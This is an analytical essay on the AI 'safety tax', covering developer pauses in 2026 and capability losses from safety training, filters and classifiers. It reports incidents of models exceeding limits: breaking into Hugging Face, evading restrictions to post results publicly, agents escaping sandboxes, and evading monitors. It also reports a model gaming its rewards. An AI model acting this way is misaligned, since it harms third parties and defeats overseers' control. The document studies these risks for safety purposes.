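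The main limit on using AI to do safety research is that the AI needs something to optimise, so people must first know what they are looking for and build a good test for it. With such tests, the search for a repair may take days instead of months. The remaining late work is finding faults that nobody anticipated and deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could do this remaining work badly without anyone noticing. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks with no reliable way to check the answer. Automated researchers might produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs catch. This could happen even if the automated researchers weren't trying to deceive anyone. It would be worse than an obvious failure because the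 developer would launch the system, when it could have waited had it known the safety work had failed.

In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax needed to avoid an existential catastrophe is fairly low for AI at around the human level, because such systems have limited ways to threaten humanity as a whole, and peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. He also points out that AI is unusual among dangerous technologies because earlier systems can change how well people cope with later ones, by doing safety research or helping rivals coordinate.

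If he is right, the largest block of late safety work will arrive when AI already does much of the research on both safety and capability. Suppose AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast. Six months of safety work then takes about 18 days, but a rival makes six months of progress in the same 18 days, so the front-runner is no better off. Any observation that still takes two months would delay it by the equivalent of 20 months at the old pace. AI helps a careful developer in a race only if it speeds up safety work more than capability research. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

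### When is a system finished?

Bostrom's examples have a clear moment when the AI has been built but not yet launched, which real developers don't have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage, in which staff train and test models in isolated environments; an internal stage, in which employees use them for practical work; and an external stage, in which customers do. Developers also keep training models after release, so an audit of a model's March version may not hold for the version customers use in June.

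A model can do harm before any of these stages is over, so safety work that waits until training ends can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal tests and broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. Two months later, the company published six more reports of misbehaviour, all from training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

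OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company planned to deploy it. After the July break-in, OpenAI also required monitoring of all training and testing that gave its stronger models access to tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

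In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers should explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

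OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. The company calls full safety cases a "north star", but admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. For the same reason, staff probably can't write the whole case in advance. They can describe the containment and monitoring before the run begins, but they can't gather evidence about how the model behaves at a new level of capability until it reaches that level.

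Such a rule would replace one late block of safety work with a series of smaller ones. This could delay a developer more in a race, because engineers can start on the next model while auditors examine a finished one, but a halt in the middle of training stops capability work. A developer that stops each training run four times, for a week each time, loses nearly a month on every model.

The halts may be short if staff can gather the evidence while training continues. They may also save time later, because a developer that finds a fault halfway through can change the training and carry on, but may have to redo months of work if it finds the fault at the end. OpenAI said in November that its new requirements slow its releases, but it didn't say by how much.

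## How long have real safety pauses lasted, and what did they cost?

Developers rarely say how much safety work delays them, but they have disclosed enough pauses to give a rough idea. When they stopped training, they usually started again within six weeks. They held some finished models back for longer, about four months for Anthropic's Mythos and seven for OpenAI's GPT-4. The table lists pauses announced up to November 30, 2026.

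| Developer | When | What stopped | Reason | How long | Restarted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aug 2022 – Mar 2023 | Release of GPT-4 | Safety work and other post-training | 7 months | Released |
| Anthropic | Feb – June 2026 | General release of a Mythos-class model | Cyber safeguards not ready | 4 months | Released |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Training of Mythos Preview | Model gamed its rewards | 3 days of training undone | Yes |
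| Anthropic | Apr 2026 | Changes to training environments | Faulty environments | About a month | Yes |
| OpenAI | Before July 2026 | Internal use of a long-running model | Model evaded restrictions | Not disclosed | For limited use |
| OpenAI | July – Aug 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in | 2 weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI | Until Aug 28, 2026 | Its largest reinforcement learning run | New security requirements | Perhaps 5½ weeks | Yes |
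| OpenAI | Aug 2026 | Parts of Astra's development and its release | Possible "Critical" cyber abilities | Several weeks | Released in September |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Cyber evaluations | Break-ins during tests | Not disclosed | Yes, by Aug 31 |
| Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Mostly |
| Meta | By Sept 2026 | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
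| OpenAI | Sept 20 – Oct 1, 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sept 28, 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behaviour | Shelved | GPT-6.2 followed in November |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Higher security and alignment standards | At least 6 weeks | Due in January |
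| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | General release of some new models | Misuse filters need work | Open-ended | No |

### Finished models that had to wait

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned, the same length of time as in Bostrom's example. But not all post-training is safety work, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner OpenAI could have released GPT-4 without the safety work. OpenAI didn't lose its lead by waiting, since GPT-4 remained the best model for almost a year after its release, or about 19 months after its training ended.

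Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos matches Bostrom's first condition more closely. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the length of the hold in October 2026. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but hadn't finished the safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave the model to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences, and opened it to the public in June once the safeguards were ready. Amodei was answering a critic who had accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence, so he had a reason to stress what the company had given up.

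OpenAI went through something similar with GPT-6 Astra, but faster. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out abilities at the "Critical" level of its safety rules. It told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at that level but judged its safeguards good enough for release, and customers had it within days. The company had never published a release date, so the length of the delay is unknown, but about four weeks passed between the warning and the launch.

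Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that improvement came from the extra weeks and how much from training it had planned anyway.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company had planned to release the model in October but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited a few weeks longer for an upgrade. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

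### The Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This incident led directly to several of that summer's pauses.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

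OpenAI held its largest training run until August 28 but doesn't say when the hold began. If it began when the company announced the break-in on July 21, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that smaller training runs continued in the meantime and that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported another incident from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while engineers strengthened the test environments' isolation. Both had resumed by the end of August.

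Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. Most had restarted by August 31, but some were waiting for staff to review them by hand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

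OpenAI had to stop training again on September 20, about three weeks after restarting its largest training run. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they escaped to the internet through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after a pause of eleven days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

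### Pauses that developers started themselves

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it got around its restrictions several times, though none of these cases involved a break-in at another company. In one test before the July incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, the company had restored limited access several weeks earlier.

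In February, Anthropic threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. The same month, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most of those teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work. Few outsiders would have seen any of this as a pause, but it took staff time that could have gone into new products.

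The clearest planned pause came in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted the delay (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

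Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. If the new model made research 20% faster, for example, each wait would delay that research by a little over two days.

### Did rivals get ahead?

Anthropic's biggest loss from holding back Mythos was probably its place in the rankings. Amodei wrote that the company likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. Epoch AI's index fits that account, since Claude Fable 5 was only about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June, while a similar model might have been well ahead in February. But nobody knows what OpenAI would have released, or how soon, if Anthropic had gone first.

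Despite its delay, Astra took first place on the same index when it came out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's eleven-day pause, and by October the two models were tied for first. The pause can't have caused the tie, because OpenAI's customers could still use Astra while training was stopped. A pause in training affects the ranking later, by delaying the next model.

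OpenAI may have lost more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 might have kept OpenAI ahead, but OpenAI published no score for it. OpenAI didn't fall far behind, since GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November.

### Customers and investors

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by September 11, Astra was using so much of OpenAI's computing power that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This suggests that the summer's few weeks of delays did little harm to demand for a strong model, though some customers may have signed contracts with a rival in August.

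Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei mentioned "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but the essay gives no amounts.

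Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought the six-week November delay would cost. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's essay, eleven days after the company joined the stock market. But techtrenches.dev, a sceptical blog, points out that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors who had read the document Anthropic filed before the listing also already knew about a pretraining delay of more than a month.

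### What a pause in one stage costs

During a six-week delay to pretraining, a company can still improve existing models through post-training, test new ideas on small models or prepare data for the next run. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computing power to post-training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the delay might barely slow its progress. Another reader argued that it was more than a delay, since Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capability work to safety.

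How much the pause delays the next model depends on whether that model was waiting for the paused step. If engineers were ready to begin pretraining in November, every later step moves back by six weeks, even if they do other work in the meantime. If the new data centre or the training data wouldn't have been ready until late December, the company loses only a week or two. Anthropic hasn't published the schedule that would show which is true.

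According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week pause would lose as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have a year earlier.

The summer pauses are even weaker evidence of how pausing alone affects a developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training at about the same time. Their delays partly offset each other, although each company lost time against any other developer that kept training.

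### Can outsiders check?

Most of the dates and reasons come from the companies themselves. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes the schedule changed in some way, because false statements in a stock market filing carry legal risk.

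Companies can also be wrong about their own systems. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest of the company's break-ins happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. OpenAI's repairs are hard to confirm. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found ways for agents to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

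An eleven-day pause could mean that the safety work was quick, or that the developer restarted before it had done enough. The second escape at OpenAI, soon after it tightened security in August, is some evidence that the first round of work was incomplete.

### Are these the pauses Bostrom had in mind?

OpenAI halted training twice, in the summer and in September, for a total of 25 days, about a seventh of Bostrom's six months. Anthropic's pretraining delay will last about a quarter of the six months if it ends on time, and the hold on Mythos lasted about two-thirds. Only GPT-4's release was held back for more than six months, at a time when OpenAI had far more room to delay than any leading developer has had since.

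Bostrom, though, was imagining the work of bringing a finished and possibly superhuman AI under control. In 2026, developers mostly spent their pauses repairing test environments, adding monitors and blocking misuse. Engineers can do much of that quickly because they know what a secure system should look like. A developer might need much longer if it found that a very capable model had its own goals and the developer didn't know how to change them.

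Many of the pauses also began after something went wrong in public. After OpenAI's models broke into another company, carrying on as before could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, so stopping may have been the cheaper choice even for a company that cared only about profit. Bostrom's front-runner has to give up its lead without any such scandal, because of a danger that perhaps only its own staff can see.

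The hold on Mythos, the delay to Astra and Anthropic's pretraining delay are better evidence of what developers will do in that position, because none of them followed a break-in by the model concerned. They suggest that a leading company will sometimes voluntarily give up weeks or a few months. Giving up six months would be a much bigger sacrifice, because Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The front-runner would usually lose first place unless its rivals slowed down too.

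## How much capability does safety training take away?

Safety training could lower a model's performance even if its developer never paused. Measured losses range from zero to about two-thirds of a small reasoning model's test score, and some large models have scored better after the training. Much of this variation comes from how researchers train the models and what they compare them with.

### How a safer model can become a weaker one

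Safety training usually adjusts the same weights that hold everything the model learned in pretraining. Nothing in the process protects abilities that the safety examples don't use, so a change that makes refusals more likely can also make the model worse at algebra or French. Researchers call this forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the alignment tax, the capability lost to safety training, as a forgetting problem.

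A model can also keep its knowledge but refuse to use it. For example, it may respond to a question about how to kill a frozen program with a lecture about violence. General tests hardly detect such refusals because their questions rarely trigger safety behaviour, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out. That study therefore uses harmless requests that sound sensitive.

Finally, helpfulness and safety can conflict. A full answer about poisons helps both a toxicology student and a poisoner, so a model that can't tell them apart must either give the student a less useful answer or help the poisoner.

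A loss of five points means little unless we know how much safer the model became. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes bringing each model to a fixed safety target and then measuring the capability lost, either on tests or, much as Leike suggested, in compute. Measuring in compute would make it easier to convert the penalty into months, but the results below are mostly test scores.

### InstructGPT's lost skills

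OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, put GPT-3 through the post-training steps that Leike described, ending with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Hired reviewers compared the models' answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

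On standard tests, though, the first version of the training made the model worse. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed text from GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning, so that each update also pushed the model to keep predicting ordinary text well. These are the scores of the largest models when each prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After training on feedback | With original data mixed in |
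|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and calculation (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Predicting what happens next (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the old data recovered most of the losses without making reviewers like the answers less, but it doubled the training time for that stage. A simpler remedy, penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, failed on the smallest model even at 100 times the usual penalty.

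Scores recovered less fully when the prompts contained no worked examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and then rose only to 15.2.

The final reinforcement learning run used about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Leike's estimate of 5–20% is higher because it covers all development costs.

InstructGPT is weaker evidence about safety than about usefulness. OpenAI found a cheap way to make a model do what people ask, which includes some things a safe model should refuse. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, and when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model offered tips. When told to complete sentences offensively, it scored 0.40 on an automated toxicity scale, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

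### Do larger models lose less?

Anthropic included harmlessness in its own experiment the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of conversations. In one, workers asked the model for help and chose the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two, which training then discouraged.

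After safety training, small models did much worse on standard language tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompts had no worked examples, and about the same when the prompts included some. Worked examples were enough for models without this training to catch up, so the training probably made existing skills easier to use and added few new ones. Bai and colleagues mention that the larger models may also have done better because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so suited them more.

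Larger models also found it easier to combine helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained preference models, which score answers as a reward model does. A model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

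Some early versions of the assistant were too cautious and recommended therapy or professional help in response to almost any sensitive remark. Bai and colleagues think refusing was easier to learn than helping, because a model only has to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it. They partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help.

### Averaging the old model with the new one

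Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked how OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, lost abilities during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As training continued and the model's answers earned higher rewards, its translation and reading scores kept falling. Its score on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell too.

The researchers compared several remedies, including stopping early and penalising large changes. The best trade-off came from replacing each of the model's weights with a weighted average of its values before and after the feedback training. They attribute this to the two models relying on partly different clues, which gives the averaged model more clues to use. Averaging helped most in the early layers, which handle basics that every task needs, such as the meanings of words.

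With different mixing ratios for different layers, the method slightly improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other developers had already trained. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and it beat GPT-4 in 9.3% of comparisons instead of 8.1%. The method reduced the capability loss but didn't eliminate it. Developers can apply it after training, so it adds little delay.

Lin and colleagues also tried OpenAI's idea of reusing old training data. This method did worse than averaging on two of three tests, even with four times as much old data as feedback data. They suggest this was because the reused sample covered only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

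### What happened to reasoning models?

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, made the problem more urgent because the training that teaches them to reason can undo earlier safety training. Developers then have to restore the model's safety, and *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much capability this takes away.

The researchers started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the chain of thought before each refusal was a single sentence saying that the model should not answer. In the other, SafeChain, the model reasoned at length before refusing. They then tested the model on 1,000 new harmful questions and on mathematics and science.

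| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (advanced science) | MATH500 (maths problems) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's reasoning score, leaving it lower than before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

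The tradeoff differed for other models. For a DeepSeek model of the same size, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by one point and reduced harmful answers from 51% to 42%. For a third model, LIMO, it lowered the score by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. I think their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. DirectRefusal trained the model to stop thinking after one sentence and included no ordinary questions that required longer thinking, so some damage to its reasoning was to be expected. The training took ten minutes on eight chips. AIME has only 30 problems, so a ten-point drop means three more wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning.

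### Can better training avoid the loss?

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on the earlier experiment, repeated it on a model with 7 billion parameters in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They found an even larger loss, with DirectRefusal cutting the average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. They suspected that learning from examples written by people or other models had pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning.

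They therefore asked the model to put each example into its own words and trained it on the reworded version. Its reasoning score after training was 48.7%, so it lost 9 points instead of 39. On three safety tests, an average of 96.3% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after training on the original examples.

Those safety scores may not hold on other tests. After training on a different dataset, R1-ACT, the model gave safe answers 98.4% of the time on the same three tests but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions on a fourth.

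In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the DirectRefusal examples but restricted how training could change the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a simple correction to each table of weights. In the simplest form, rank 1, the correction to a 5,000 by 5,000 table has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million, so training has far less room to disturb the model's other behavior.

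LoRA made three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as ordinary training did, and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The largest model lost a little on coding tests, while the smallest improved. This is good evidence that the trade-off between safety and reasoning can be avoided, because the training used the same dataset that did so much damage in the earlier study. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. LoRA also didn't avoid the trade-off in a model that could follow instructions but hadn't had reasoning training.

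Other remedies change the algorithm or the source of the examples:

- *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning, where training on fixed examples had damaged reasoning. It leaves larger models to future work.
- *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts safety updates to directions that should leave the model's general abilities unchanged.
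- *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) finds that the conflict is concentrated in certain components of the network. When researchers trained the components with the most conflict, a Mistral model scored 27.8% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely better than guessing. Correcting the updates that conflicted raised the score to 51.4%.
- *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, much as Xie and colleagues have it reword existing ones.

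Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that a program can check. The number of partly successful remedies suggests that much of the loss in the 2025 study came from crude training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, advises developers to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

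### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. The filter works in stages, using simple rules and a classifier, a small model that sorts documents, to find what to remove. The researchers trained the classifier on examples labelled by experts, and included general biology papers so that it would learn not to flag them.

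According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier developers use at least basic filtering of training data, and good filters are highly effective at suppressing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering can also make open-weight models harder to misuse, because there is less hidden knowledge to recover.

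Filtering should add little to the computation needed to train a large model. Suppose a classifier with 400 million parameters reads every document that a model with 7 billion parameters will train on. Training on a document takes about three times as much computation per parameter as reading it, so the classifier adds about 1.9% to the computation for training. If simple rules first clear nine documents out of ten, the classifier adds about 0.2%. For a model a hundred times larger, these percentages would be a hundred times smaller. The safety report still lists high costs among the obstacles to filtering. Besides computation, filtering requires experts to label examples and check mistakes.

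Filtering mainly threatens general ability when it removes harmless documents by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly removes 1% of the rest would discard 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. That is only about 1% of the data, but if most of it is about biology, the model could lose a lot of biology knowledge with little change in its average score. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which filtering out harmful text made a model slightly worse at predicting language. Removing only the dangerous passages, as the token-level study proposes, would keep the rest of each document.

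Developers can also add material to the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) mixed in synthetic text intended to encourage good behaviour and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods that, like this one, reduce performance only slightly and fit into their existing training.

Even a perfect filter would carry a performance penalty, because its purpose is to remove a capability. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is less useful to someone designing a vaccine, and a rival that skips the filter can sell to that customer.

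### Does safety pay for itself?

Bai and colleagues argued that developers have little reason to release a model without alignment training, because the training makes it easier to use and no less capable. If so, the tax is negative, and a developer that wants to win the race should do more safety training. Bostrom's second condition would then fail even without regulation or altruism from executives.

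Some kinds of safety probably make models more useful. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3. When a task required it to stick to a supplied text, it made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its losses on standard tests also mattered less than they might seem to, because only about 18% of customers' requests resembled the classification and question-answering tasks common in those tests. Reliability should become more valuable as customers give models longer jobs. A company won't want to give an AI access to its accounts if the AI ignores limits on what it may do.

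But these results compare a trained model with a raw one, and a racing developer would never sell the raw one. It would instead sell a polished model that follows instructions, without the parts of safety training that customers don't value. The right baseline for the safety tax is therefore a model trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues trained such models and found them far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained to be both helpful and harmless.

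Customers with legitimate purposes also lose something when a model refuses dangerous requests. A security team, for example, may need a working attack to test its defences. Refusing mostly benefits people who aren't customers, so the market gives the developer little reward for it.

Customers can't see other safety properties. Two models could do equally good work for a year even though one would deceive its developer if it could get away with it. Nobody would pay more for the honest model without a way to tell them apart. What customers want can also conflict with what is good for others. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

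### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of the reasoning experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues had already warned that results from small models could be misleading about large ones. The loss may be smaller at the frontier, because larger models forget less when they learn something new. Frontier developers also have their original training data, so they can mix safety examples with mathematics and code. They can also use reinforcement learning and start again if the scores fall. An academic team that downloads a finished model usually can't do all of this.

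Training for harder kinds of safety may take away more capability, however. Refusing a harmful question is a simple behaviour, and Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce it. That simplicity is also part of why LoRA works, since in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's mathematical analysis a small correction is enough only if the new behaviour is simple. Keeping a very capable AI within its authority during days of independent work is unlikely to be simple, because the AI has to judge thousands of actions that no single rule covers.

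Some of the loss may also be inherent in safe behaviour. An AI that has to ask permission, check its work and pass up effective shortcuts will finish later than one that doesn't, however well its developer trains it. The refusal experiments don't measure this delay, though it is closer to what Bostrom meant when he wrote about limiting what a system can do.

A small loss of capability can be a bad sign. According to the shallow alignment hypothesis, some safety training changes a model's responses more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* finds evidence consistent with this in some models, but not enough to say that it is generally true. Where it is true, the training may take away little capability because it leaves most of that knowledge and reasoning unchanged, and anyone who gets past the model's refusals can still use its dangerous abilities. Developers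 that don't trust the training alone then have to add filters and monitors around the running model, which have drawbacks of their own.

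## What do safeguards cost once a system is running?

Safeguards keep using resources and limiting what a model can do for as long as people use it. Filters and monitors need computing power. They block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and some keep users from abilities the model has. If a person has to approve an AI's actions, the AI also spends time waiting.

Customers bear much of the performance loss from safeguards. A developer that filters out the public's questions about viruses can still let its own researchers use the model without the filter, so it may lose sales without falling behind in research. Bostrom's handicap was worse because the developer had no faster version that was safe to use.

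### How filters became cheap

Anthropic has published detailed figures for the filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, listing what Claude may discuss, such as high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. They had a language model write examples of both and used these to train two classifiers. One checks each request, and the other scores the answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway.

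According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary on the company's website, a model filtered by classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it in automated tests on chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't a statistically significant increase.

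Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter harder to beat and had it use less computation. They first gave a single classifier the request and the answer together, which caught more attacks but used 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they had a smaller classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about one in ten, to the larger classifier.

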